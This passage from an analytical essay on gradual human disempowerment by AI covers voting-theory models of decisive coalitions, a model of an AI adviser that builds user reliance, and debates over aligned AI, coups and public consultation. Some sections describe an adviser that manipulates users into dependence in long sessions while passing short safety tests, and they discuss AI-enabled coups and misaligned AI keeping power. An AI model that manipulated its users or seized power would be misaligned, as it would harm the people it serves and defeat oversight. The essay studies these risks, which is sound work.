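- one prefers the car park, then the lifts, then the stairwells.

The lifts beat the stairwells by three votes to two, the stairwells beat the car park by four to one, and the car park beats the lifts by three to two. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Whoever picks the two finalists also picks the winner, because each option wins if the one that beats it is left out.

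A human chair could do the same, so agenda control isn't unique to AI. But in a case like the housing office, the officials had stopped reading the 6,000 comments, and nobody else could say what the shortlist had left out.

### One coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux find that all three pathways lead to a formally defined end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They suggest monitoring how far a decision process is from that state.

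Social choice theorists have studied a very similar problem without AI. Under the conditions in *Arrovian juntas*, the members shared by two overlapping decisive coalitions also form a decisive coalition. There can therefore be only one minimal decisive coalition, because two different ones would share a smaller decisive coalition and so wouldn't be minimal. Its members, called an oligarchy, can impose anything they agree on, and each has a veto. The five-person board has no such oligarchy because two of its majorities may share only one member, who can't decide anything alone.

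Arrow's theorem goes further. Suppose a rule for ranking three or more options always produces a consistent ranking, whatever people's preferences. Suppose it also respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options using only how people rank those two. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* proves that the decisive coalitions then form an "ultrafilter", so if you split any decisive coalition into two groups, exactly one of them is decisive. Everyone together is decisive, so you can start with all the voters and repeatedly halve the decisive group. With a thousand voters, about ten halvings leave a single person, who is a dictator.

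Real boards avoid having a dictator by breaking one of Arrow's conditions. Majority rule breaks the consistency condition, as the cycle of lifts, stairwells and car park shows. An AI system that turned residents' rankings into one consistent list would have to make one resident a dictator if it met all of Arrow's conditions. The office could avoid that by relaxing another condition, or by letting residents grade the options instead of only ranking them.

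An end state with only one minimal coalition does not by itself show that people have lost influence. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and we would not call the jurors disempowered. A human dictatorship also has only one, the dictator alone. We need to know who is in the coalition to tell whether people have lost influence to AI, to each other, or not at all. Membership also matters for comparing this approach with simpler ones. Sienicki and Sienicki measure effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and they acknowledge that this leaves open how influence is distributed among people.

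The mathematics also doesn't imply that the end state is permanent. Boudreaux, writing for RAND, argues that it might be, because people would have lost skills, because of the cost of removing AI, and because the AIs in control would have to choose to give power back. Hendrycks and colleagues also give the first two reasons. All three are plausible, but they are predictions about AI systems and institutions, and none follows from the definition of a coalition. The model establishes that there is a worst point and gives us a way to measure the distance to it, but it can't show whether we are moving towards it.

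### The member who always approves

Suppose three of the five board members approve whatever an AI system recommends. The board still has ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans, because any of the three could vote differently. In practice, though, the board adopts every recommendation the system makes.

The metrics miss this deference because they describe what members could do under the rules. The sociologist James Coleman made the same point about his own analysis of voting power in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). He thought the analysis was useful for predicting behaviour but not sufficient on its own. Deference is a plausible worry, since a randomised trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, found that experts went with an AI agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions.

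Coalition counts can also understate the influence of AI members. The count of 35 treats all seven members as independent, but two copies of the same model might always vote together. If they do, and the five humans vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the AIs decide the outcome whenever the humans split three to two, which happens 62.5% of the time. That is a lot of influence for two votes out of seven, and whoever supplies the model may be able to influence both.

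Boudreaux suggests warning signs that don't depend on formal rules, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess such effects. But a falling override rate could mean either that the recommendations have improved or that people have stopped checking them. Knowing how people come to stop checking helps distinguish the two.

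### An adviser that can only talk

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models a person who receives a message from an AI adviser in each round. With probability ε she does what the message recommends, and otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. The paper's central assumption is that ε isn't fixed, because the adviser's own messages change it:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

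Here η is how much a message builds reliance, for example by flattering her, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, ε goes from 0 to 10%, then 19%, then 27%. The increases shrink because she has less independent behaviour left to give up. If δ is 0.05 instead, ε levels off at two-thirds. The paper compares this to a driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions, finds that they are usually right, and a year later still wants to go to the same places but can't reconstruct the route alone.

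The paper defines a person's power as what she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. In its smallest example, she chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without the adviser, she would always choose the hard task. An adviser that always recommends the easy task persuades her with probability ε, so she can guarantee herself only 1 − ε per round on average.

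From this the paper builds a disempowerment index, which compares what she could have attained without the adviser at the start with what she can expect now:

disempowerment = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for help

Displacement is the damage already done to her situation, for example if she gave up a good job on the adviser's recommendation. The lost guarantee is what she can no longer be sure of in future because she now follows the advice so often. The credit applies when the adviser treats her better than the worst one would.

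Because of that credit, the index can be zero even when she has lost a lot of control. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, she does it every time and is no worse off. But as the paper notes, the adviser's kindness does not restore her guarantee, which is still only 1 − ε. She is like the residents who get the park they wanted from a system that would have built it whatever they wanted. The guarantee is therefore a better measure than the index if we care about influence as well as welfare.

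The paper proves that, whatever her goal, relying more on the adviser never increases what she can guarantee herself. The proof assumes "echo", meaning that the adviser can recommend anything she might have done on her own. Without echo, more reliance could weaken the adviser. For example, an adviser that wanted her to do the hard task but could only recommend the easy one would do better if she ignored it. Echo is realistic for chatbots because they can recommend almost anything.

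The model also assumes, less realistically, that she learns nothing from advice she doesn't follow. Real drivers sometimes hear "turn left", guess that there is traffic ahead, and choose a third route. The paper shows that a person who learns from advice like this can guarantee herself at least as much as one who doesn't, although both are equally powerless once ε reaches 100%. It leaves open whether her guarantee falls steadily as ε rises towards 100%. The model also lets reliance depend on how engaging the messages are but not on whether the advice is good, so it describes a credulous user better than a careful one.

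### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

An AI adviser might make people rely on it without aiming to control them. Suppose its developer rewards it for the approval it gets in each round, and people who rely on it approve more readily because they second-guess it less. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it gets a little less approval in the current round, but it increases approval in later rounds.

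In the paper's example, such a message loses the adviser 0.1 of approval and raises ε by one percentage point, which is worth an extra 0.01 in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. If it sends the message at the start of a fifteen-round session, the later gains total about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. In a sixteen-round session, they total about 0.102. The best strategy is therefore to build reliance only if the session lasts at least sixteen rounds. With no limit on the session, the adviser would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until she followed it about 47% of the time.

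The numbers are illustrative, and a real chatbot is unlikely to change its behaviour at exactly the sixteenth message. But the same adviser with the same rewards can be harmless in short conversations and manipulative in long ones, so a safety test that uses only short conversations might miss the manipulation.

Checking how far each message could move her behaviour doesn't help either. No message can move it by more than her current level of reliance, so if the check sets its limit at that level, every message passes, including those that make her more reliant later.

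### What a cap on influence achieves

The paper then considers a cap that keeps ε below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation. This limits how much of her guarantee she can lose, but the cap may have to be very tight. If she values each round 5% less than the one before, a 1% cap ensures that she loses at most a fifth of everything at stake. With a 5% cap, the limit rises to everything at stake, so the cap ensures nothing. These limits cover the worst case, in which one bad step can ruin every later round. In the example with the hard and easy tasks, where each round starts afresh, a 5% cap would limit the loss to 5%.

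A cap also doesn't prevent displacement. Suppose she is in a good situation, and in every round the adviser pushes her towards a bad one from which she could never return. With ε capped at 5%, she has about a 49% chance of still being in the good situation after fourteen rounds, and less than 5% after sixty. A small influence is enough to displace her if the adviser can keep trying and she can't undo a mistake. A city that capped an AI system's influence over which estates to repaint might be reasonably safe, but the same cap would be much less reassuring if the system advised on which estates to demolish.

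The adviser may still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap. Resetting its influence every fifteen rounds would remove that reason in the paper's example, though a very persuasive adviser could still gain a lot of influence within one session. Neither safeguard restores skills that people lose through disuse. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset discards useful memory. Someone also has to enforce the cap from outside. The paper acknowledges that the people in any institution enforcing it would use AI themselves, and that the guarantee covers a single relationship, not a whole society.

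### Five people with the same adviser

The two models are easy to combine. In an invented example, each member of the board of five humans consults the same AI adviser before voting. Each follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise votes as they would have without it. The table shows how often the adviser's option wins.

| Reliance of each member (ε) | If all five would have opposed the option | If three would have opposed it and two supported it |
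|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 27% |
| 20% | 6% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% |

Voting protects a board whose members agree with one another and rarely defer to the adviser. At 20% reliance, a single official would give in to the adviser 20% of the time, but the board would do so only 6% of the time. Above 50% reliance, the board gives in more often than a single official would. In a close vote, the adviser needs to win over only one of three opponents, so even light reliance makes a large difference. These figures assume that members defer independently of each other. If they all deferred on the same questions, perhaps the technical ones, the board would be no safer than a single official when its members agreed.

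In every row of this table, Moon and Boudreaux's metrics would be the same as before the adviser arrived, with ten minimal coalitions of three humans each.

Both models take people's preferences as given. The supplement to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* relates its mathematics to three kinds of power that political theorists distinguish: getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, keeping options off the table, and shaping what people want. It leaves the third to future work. An adviser that slowly persuaded the board to care less about lifts would leave the coalitions unchanged and wouldn't need anyone to defer to it when voting. The members would vote for the stairwells because they wanted to, so they would have no complaint to report.

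## The view that aligned AI keeps people in charge, or that the danger is a few powerful people

The AI adviser in the last model could make people rely on it, or slowly change what they wanted. Many critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis think the outlook would be very different if each person's adviser were loyal to that person. A loyal adviser would warn its user that she was losing influence, so she could do something about it.

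Some of these critics argue that aligned AI (here, AI that does what its user wants) would keep at least some people in charge. Others argue that the convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI, which pursues goals its users don't share, or end with a few people holding most of the power. Both groups mainly dispute that everyone, including presidents and chief executives, could lose influence, and neither promises that ordinary people will keep theirs.

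### If everyone had a loyal AI

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who was the sceptic in the debate about the two teams, defends the view that aligned AI keeps people in charge. He assumes that engineers have learned to make an AI system serve one particular person, which researchers call single-single alignment. People would then ask their AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government. If the systems predicted that an arrangement would leave all humans powerless, people would choose another.

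A hypothetical haulage company's board wants to hand all management to an AI system whose mission is to move freight efficiently. A shareholder asks her own AI whether she will still control her investment in twenty years. It tells her she probably won't, because nothing in the mission requires the new system to obey shareholders. She votes for a version that must obey them, and the other shareholders do the same for the same reason, without needing to negotiate or even trust one another. Greenblatt expects officials and voters to protect their own power in much the same way. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, everyone else could take them to court, and would still hold most of the world's resources if that failed.

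Greenblatt also thinks a loyal AI could compete with a ruthless one. It could gain money and power by the same methods, then let its owner decide how to use them. Researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption. If it holds, people could stop making everyday decisions and stay in control, like an investor who leaves everything to a fund manager but can take her money out at any time.

A defender of the thesis replied that nobody would have time to ask for advice. If AI systems can simulate a board meeting in seconds, a company that waits days for its human directors to think will fall behind. But Greenblatt's argument doesn't require the directors to consider every decision. They only need to ask now and then whether they are about to lose the company, which even very busy directors could find an afternoon to do.

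The same defender's better reply was that people may hear the warning and go ahead anyway. A loyal AI might tell its owner that it can build a successor that will beat her competitors, but that the successor has only a 90% chance of being loyal to her. If she expects to go bankrupt otherwise, she may well accept. If she accepts seven such offers, the chance that she still has a loyal system falls to about 48%. Her AI is honest each time, but she has no agreement with her competitors that would let her refuse without risking bankruptcy.

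Kulveit asks who could get this advice. He imagines a citizen whose AI agrees that people are losing influence and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then declines to explain how to achieve the reform, because its overseers are on the government's side, and offers some mental health advice instead. The example is a joke, but today's chatbots do put their developers' rules above their users' requests. There are good reasons for this, such as preventing users from getting help to build weapons. But it means the loyal AI in Greenblatt's argument is not simply a better version of today's chatbots.

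Even if the argument is right, it applies to fewer people than it seems to. It covers the haulage company's shareholders, who keep control of the company, but not its drivers, who never had a vote. Greenblatt accepts that large groups could be deluded about what is happening, that some people may use AI to grab power, and that the typical person shouldn't find his view reassuring.

### Whose wishes an institution's AI would serve

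Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, defends the view that the danger is a few powerful people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he looked for a scenario in which all humans lose power and which doesn't depend crucially on misaligned AI. He hadn't heard of one that was about as plausible as a power-seeking AI or a human coup that uses AI. He guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

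One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a danger can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones. Davidson agreed and limited the claim to the "most convincing" versions of the thesis.

Kulveit replied that critics need to say what they mean by "aligned". If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks everyone could still lose power. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that the danger goes away. But such an AI would have solved most of politics, so assuming it assumes away most of the problem under debate.

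The difference matters most inside institutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution. No particular person would direct them, and officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. The systems could instead serve the president personally, but that would turn a republic into something like a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to fight it. Davidson asks why the officials in the first case wouldn't foresee the problem and change the systems' goals. He also asks why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

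Officials might well see it coming, but a constitutional state deliberately makes it hard for any one of them to redirect the tax office. An AI system with the same safeguards would obstruct a president who wanted to use it against opponents, but also one who wanted to give power back to the public. Changing its goals would take a new law, so Davidson's answer works as long as legislators can still understand the system well enough to write one.

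Kulveit also doubts that leaders direct their institutions even today. In his view, a prime minister or chief executive gets status and money in exchange for serving the institution, and one who stops serving it doesn't keep the job for long. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours illustrates Kulveit and colleagues' argument with a company board that overrules its AI and then sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. The board is still entitled to overrule the AI, but probably won't do so again.

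Greenblatt replies that a company exists to serve its shareholders, who gain nothing by ending up powerless and can vote accordingly. Kulveit's comparison has another weakness. Most of the constraints on a chief executive today come from other people, such as investors who might sell, staff who might resign and customers who might leave. If AI replaced many of these people and obeyed the chief executive, that executive would have more freedom. The constraints on leaders today are therefore weak evidence that institutions will one day escape all human control, and they give some reason to worry about what leaders would do without them.

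### Living on capital instead of wages

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that they will still own the machines. If AI systems can't own property, all income will go to human owners. If the systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because anyone with more computer chips can add more AI workers. The systems would then have little left to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

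Humans can go on receiving all of an economy's income after automation while most people lose most of their share of it. In a hypothetical town of a hundred people, wages total 60 and are shared equally, and capital income totals 40, of which 90% goes to ten people. The other ninety receive 58 of the 100 in total. Machines then take over all the jobs, and the town still earns 100, now entirely from capital. Humans still receive all of it, but the ninety get only 10. If automation also makes the town ten times richer, the ninety get 100 and are better off than when they worked, but their share of the town's spending power has still fallen from 58% to 10%.

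Davidson says that economic power would become very concentrated but would stay with humans. A commenter replied that AI systems might not remain poor, since some would earn more than they cost to run, as successful companies do, and could invest the difference.

One of Kulveit's doubts about living on capital was that it may be hard to own a slice of a radically changing economy, because the most valuable companies might be new. Someone replying on his behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter pointed out that most AI systems could not legally invest in them either, so the restriction favoured the people who could. That is a reason to expect power to concentrate among those people rather than pass to AI.

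Kulveit's point about property is stronger. Owners rely on the state to enforce their rights, so people who live on capital or taxes depend more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do now, since property already needs state protection. The reply was that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

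This is the basis of Kulveit's charge that critics only move the problem to another domain. When he asks how people will keep economic power without wages, they point to taxes and property law, which depend on a state that serves its people. When he asks why the state would go on serving its people, they point to the people's wealth. Davidson fairly replies that if the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, they could keep one another healthy, since they start out fairly healthy. Neither side has shown whether they will strengthen or weaken one another. In the invented town, the outcome probably depends on whether the ninety vote themselves a larger share of the capital before or after their wages disappear.

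They disagree about culture for a similar reason. Davidson expects people with money to decide which books, films and ideas succeed, even if AI produces most of them. He thinks people who chose harmful ones would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were doing well. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want to buy. He points to anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that he thinks have influenced Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson replies that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture. But humans also own today's clickbait sites, and that hasn't led the owners to protect their readers.

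### A few people with obedient machines

Davidson worries much more about power concentration, which could happen in two ways. One is slow and can happen without anyone planning it. As governments stop needing their citizens' labour, capital owners, executives and officials gain influence, while everyone else loses it through ordinary competition. Davidson finds Kulveit and colleagues' argument much more convincing as an account of this process than of how all humans lose power.

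The other is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power illegally. Davidson considers it the greater danger because it would concentrate power even further. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs a hundred officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them cooperate is only 0.6%. If copies of a single AI system do the officers' jobs and share a single 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is 95%. Real officers influence one another, and a plot can survive a few refusals, so the true gap is smaller, but a hundred copies of one system would still provide much less protection than a hundred people.

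A group could get such a system in several ways, none of which requires an AI that pursues its own goals. A head of state could order an automated army to obey them personally. A developer could secretly train an AI to be loyal to the company's chief executive, then sell it to the government. A few people could keep the best systems for hacking and military planning to themselves.

Making each AI loyal to its user does not protect against a coup, because a coup leader is also a user. Systems that refused illegal orders would help, but they would put the law before their user, which is a different kind of alignment from the one in Greenblatt's argument. A coup would also be risky for its leaders, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them. With few humans left to keep it in check, a misaligned system could keep that power for itself.

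A few dozen people might therefore end up in charge of the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power too, because they could all get honest advice from AI and there would be few enough of them to negotiate. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate.

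One of Kulveit's co-authors finds it easy to imagine a leader knowingly accepting a century of wealth and power, after which the leader's AI would take over and do as it pleased. Once some leaders accepted such terms, others would have to do the same or lose their position sooner. The leaders might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. Another commenter asked why honest AI advice would make so much difference when political leaders so often choose bad advisers now.

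Davidson gave one of the best arguments against his own view. Two countries that wanted a binding agreement might each need to check that the other's AI would keep to it, which would mean letting a foreign AI inspect all the training data and code. Neither country would let in a foreign AI that it hadn't inspected first, so the checks could never begin. Even so, Davidson concluded that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI was coherent but not a major threat.

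### Whether kings lost power gradually or by force

Both sides appeal to the history of monarchy. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, asked how kings who began with absolute power became figureheads. He also noted that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit cites the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had considerable say over the money. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend the money.

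A commenter on Davidson's post replied that the British monarchy's loss of power was hardly gradual. Parliament's side fought Charles I and executed him in 1649. James II lost the throne in 1688, and his successor accepted much tighter limits on royal power. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers politely because they knew what could happen if they didn't. By analogy, AI systems would violently take over a few countries and the rest would then surrender peacefully. That would be much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

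The commenter is right about the seventeenth century, but the eighteenth and nineteenth fit Kulveit's account better. No British monarch since 1708 has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament. In 1760 George III handed the income from the Crown's lands to Parliament in return for a fixed annual payment, and no monarch has dismissed a government since 1834. None of these changes happened under threat of execution. Force settled in the seventeenth century who would win a direct confrontation, and over the next century and a half the monarchy lost most of its remaining influence while keeping much of its formal authority.

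People also disagree about whether the kings had so much power to begin with. One commenter argued that medieval kings depended on their nobles, who put up with them because a royal court was useful for settling disputes. When kings later tried to rule without the nobles, they removed the main reason anyone had to support them. This account fits Kulveit's wider argument fairly well, since in it people keep power only while others need them.

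Persuasion may have played a part too. The French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to much of what it stood for, because few writers on its own side were as witty. The commenter who stressed the bloodshed thought that AI might similarly talk people into giving up power, but that it could also make wit less scarce than it was in the eighteenth century. Even if only 1% of AI-written material was pro-human, it could be as entertaining as the other 99%, and people might prefer it.

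When kings lost their power, other people gained it. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, noted that most of us don't regard the aristocracy's decline as a bad thing, and has argued that a peaceful loss of human power to AI could also be good. We can't settle that from this history, because the change served commoners, who had interests of their own. The history does show that monarchs can formally remain in charge for centuries after they stop making the decisions.

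### Whether people would put up with it

Ordinary people might resist, as the kings did. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that scenarios of gradual change assume a passive public. They include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. The paper also predicts that countries will diverge, which makes a single worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely. For instance, the European Union's labour protections might soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI for its own reasons.

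The paper's main historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. They show that people do fight back, but the results were less encouraging. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry kept mechanising. The farm labourers did better, since many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back. The paper acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

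People have already resisted AI in several ways, including hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI training by planting bad data. The most successful of the paper's examples is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on how studios could use AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. The paper concedes that the protests are still too small to stop the spread of AI, but argues that movements can grow suddenly and that even the people who take part in revolutions rarely see them coming.

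But the writers won while the studios still needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose this kind of leverage along with their work. If so, resistance works best early, while people still have something to withhold.

The most useful part of the critique is the paper's response that people can act on the expectation that AI will replace them, before it does. If enough of them do, they could change how companies and governments develop AI while people still have bargaining power. The paper calls such a turning point a "social singularity". A warning about gradual disempowerment could therefore prevent it, if the warning is widely believed.

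But that depends on people recognising the threat, and a layoff is much easier to recognise than a loss of influence. In the invented city, nobody would riot because a housing office had let an AI system rank twelve estates. Tenants might protest years later when their own estate missed out again, but by then they might not know whom to protest against. Resistance could also backfire. The paper warns that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people whose jobs depend on AI may organise to defend it. The critique gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not to assume that people will end up with more influence.

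### Where the sides part

Much of the dispute is about who has to lose power before it counts as disempowerment. Greenblatt and Davidson mostly ask whether any humans will remain in control. Their view would be correct even if a hundred people kept control and eight billion others had no say. Anyone concerned with collective input would already consider that outcome a failure, and the critics' arguments give little reason to expect a better one.

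The sides also value influence differently, and no forecast about AI will settle that disagreement. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI that is wiser and less selfish than we are, and compares leaving decisions to humans in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Someone who agrees might be content with good decisions that people couldn't have changed, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves would not be.

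Other disagreements are factual, including whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Davidson expects that millions of AIs doing research, thinking over a hundred times faster than people, would either fix a small misalignment within years or be so misaligned that they would sabotage the work. In the second case, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects safe AI to remain less capable than unsafe AI, so companies under pressure would not use a solution even if they knew of one. The two-team model raises the same question of whether keeping humans in charge is a one-off disadvantage or a permanent one.

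The sides also disagree about whether honest AI advisers would be widely available. Davidson admits that companies might not sell an AI that tells customers, or the company itself, unwelcome things about the future. But an AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and he thinks this truthfulness might carry over to questions they can't check.

One of Kulveit's co-authors said his own view depends on whether groups cooperate more easily as all their members get smarter, and he wasn't sure whether they do. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a peace that human diplomats couldn't. They might also race to make irreversible threats, or the less sophisticated side might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trap. Greenblatt's loyal advisers could protect nearly everyone who has one if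 cooperation gets easier, but if it gets harder, each person could still lose despite having an excellent adviser.

Finally, the sides disagree about whether work on gradual loss of influence can wait. Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI, so it makes sense to work on coups and AI takeovers first. Kulveit's side thinks people would be losing the means to respond during that time. Waiting also makes an AI takeover more dangerous, because a misaligned AI would have less reason to keep people alive once the economy no longer needed their work.

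## The case that collective input really is too slow, costly or uninformed

People who want the public to keep its influence over AI may still doubt that consulting it is practical. Consultations were slow and expensive long before AI, and most voters have never known much about most of what governments do. An official who stops consulting the public may do so because consultation doesn't suit the decisions she now has to make. Some sceptics also argue that no method can combine a group's opinions fairly, or that participants would need information that has to stay secret.

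### Decisions that can't wait for a meeting

The defender of the two-team model called it "organizational suicide" to wait hours or weeks for people once AI can simulate their meetings in seconds. Suppose a simulated meeting takes ten seconds and a real one takes a week to arrange. A rival could hold about 60,000 simulated meetings, one after another, before the humans met once. Its decisions wouldn't have to be better than theirs, because it could correct most of its mistakes before they had decided anything.

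The blog post *The Consensus Bottleneck* predicts that new firms will overtake large existing ones by needing as little human agreement as possible. Their managers might send AI agents to meetings, or decide alone. Firms that see agreement among their own managers as a bottleneck are unlikely to wait for public input. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) describe the worry that public processes could slow AI development in democracies and leave them weaker than undemocratic rivals.

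The figure of 60,000 meetings somewhat overstates the advantage, because extra meetings may add very little information while a company waits for customers to react to new prices or a builder waits for concrete to set. In share trading or cyber defence, though, results arrive almost at once, and a week's delay could be fatal.

Public consultation can also take far longer than a week. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, people objected that the existing system might discriminate against the elderly and neglect urgent cases. Many rounds of consultation with patients, experts and advocates led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

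### Slow rules for fast decisions

The kidney example also suggests a reply. A donated kidney lasts only a day or two outside the body, so nobody could consult the public about who should receive it. Instead, the public helped shape a standing rule, which the algorithm can apply as soon as a kidney becomes available.

When an AI system has to decide within a second, people can't contribute during the decision, but they can help write the rules for it beforehand. Stock exchanges already have a rule made this way. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% in a day, trading normally stops for fifteen minutes. Computers apply the rule immediately, but exchanges and regulators spent months writing it and invited public comments.

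Requiring people to approve every decision slows a company down each time. If they set limits in advance instead, its AI can act as fast as a rival's within those limits, and the company loses only the options that the limits exclude. Those options may still be valuable, so competitive pressure remains, but it no longer comes from how slowly people make decisions.

Residents can also set a standard by judging a few cases. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montréal in which residents helped choose the criteria for a good street and rated pictures of streets. A model trained on the ratings then mapped the whole city from about 45,000 images, more than any city could ask residents about. The two studies of residents involved only 12 and 28 people, though, and a photograph can't show everything that makes a street welcoming.

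Standing rules work less well when circumstances change quickly. Suppose a rule would remain suitable for a year after a problem appears. If it takes three months to write, it is useful for nine months, but if it takes eighteen, it is out of date before it takes effect. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that an organisation could commit in advance to start a binding public process under a certain condition, such as when it is about to deploy a new model. It could also let each decision expire after two years. Committing in advance would reduce the delay in starting, but the process itself would still have to be quick.

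A rule also leaves some decisions to whoever interprets it. If residents tell a housing system to "put urgent repairs first", the system or its supplier still has to decide whether a lift that fails on frosty mornings is urgent. To keep their influence, residents would have to check how the system had applied the rule and revise the wording when they disagreed.

### What it costs to ask people properly

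A good consultation is expensive. For a local citizens' assembly of about 50 people meeting for 32 hours, Involve's *Frequently asked questions* estimates participant costs alone at £20,000–£30,000, including recruiting a representative group and giving each member a gift of about £75 a day. Organisers also need a venue, facilitators who can stop a few confident people from dominating, and experts for the members to question. According to the UK government's *Innovation in Democracy Programme workshop evidence pack*, local authorities could get up to £60,000 towards an assembly. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that Boulder, Colorado, pays each participant $1,000 and also has to cover childcare, translation and transport.

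Collective input also takes up participants' time. Fifty people who each spend 32 hours give 1,600 hours in total. If they meet for four eight-hour days, a payment of £75 a day works out at just over £9 an hour.

Organisers can't save much by cutting payments to assembly members without giving people with spare time and money more say than everyone else. DemocracyNext's *before the assembly* recommends paying members and helping with child and elder care so that under-represented groups can take part. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) argues that broad participation in AI governance consumes resources in a way that leads to injustices, and that much of it would duplicate what existing institutions already do.

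Assemblies have between 50 and 250 members, according to Involve's *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?*. They aren't larger because each added member leaves less speaking time for the others, and a larger budget can't add hours to the day. The table assumes that members share 32 hours of speaking time equally, with no time for experts, and that people read 240 words a minute.

| People taking part | Speaking time for each | Time to read a 100-word comment from everyone |
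|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 250 | 8 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 7 hours |
| 6,000 | 19 seconds | 42 hours |
| 100,000 | 1 second | 17 working weeks |

The political scientist James Fishkin described the underlying problem as a trilemma, in which it is hard to include everyone, treat them equally and let them deliberate all at once. An election includes everyone equally but involves little deliberation, while an assembly gives its members equal time to deliberate but excludes almost everyone else.

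Random selection avoids some of these problems because a sample's accuracy barely depends on the size of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people usually measures opinion to within about three percentage points. With 50 people the margin is about 14 points, so a small assembly is better at working out a sensible proposal than at measuring its popularity. In a city of 300,000, each resident would have a one in 6,000 chance of joining an assembly of 50.

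Tessler and colleagues suggest another approach, in which 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI mediator drafts a statement that each table can agree on, combines the tables' statements in groups of ten, and then combines the ten results. It never has to merge more than ten texts at a time, and a million people would need only three more rounds. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage. However, a view held by one person at every table could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people held it. Trials would be needed to find out whether such methods work in practice.

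Companies have been reluctant to pay for public participation. *Going public*, a 2023 interview study of commercial AI labs, found that staff who wanted more of it struggled to get it adopted. It seemed to take too much time and money, its benefits were hard to quantify, and few staff had the necessary skills. One interviewee was interested in doing more but expected work on making language models truthful to take priority.

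Mushkani replies that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure and should do the same for AI systems that affect public space, spending more where the risks are greater. Cities should compare the cost of consultation with the cost of a harmful system, including repairs and lost public trust. The comparison works best for standing rules. A £60,000 assembly costs six pence per decision if it writes a rule that governs a million decisions, but it would not be worth the money for a single minor decision, such as the colour of a stairwell.

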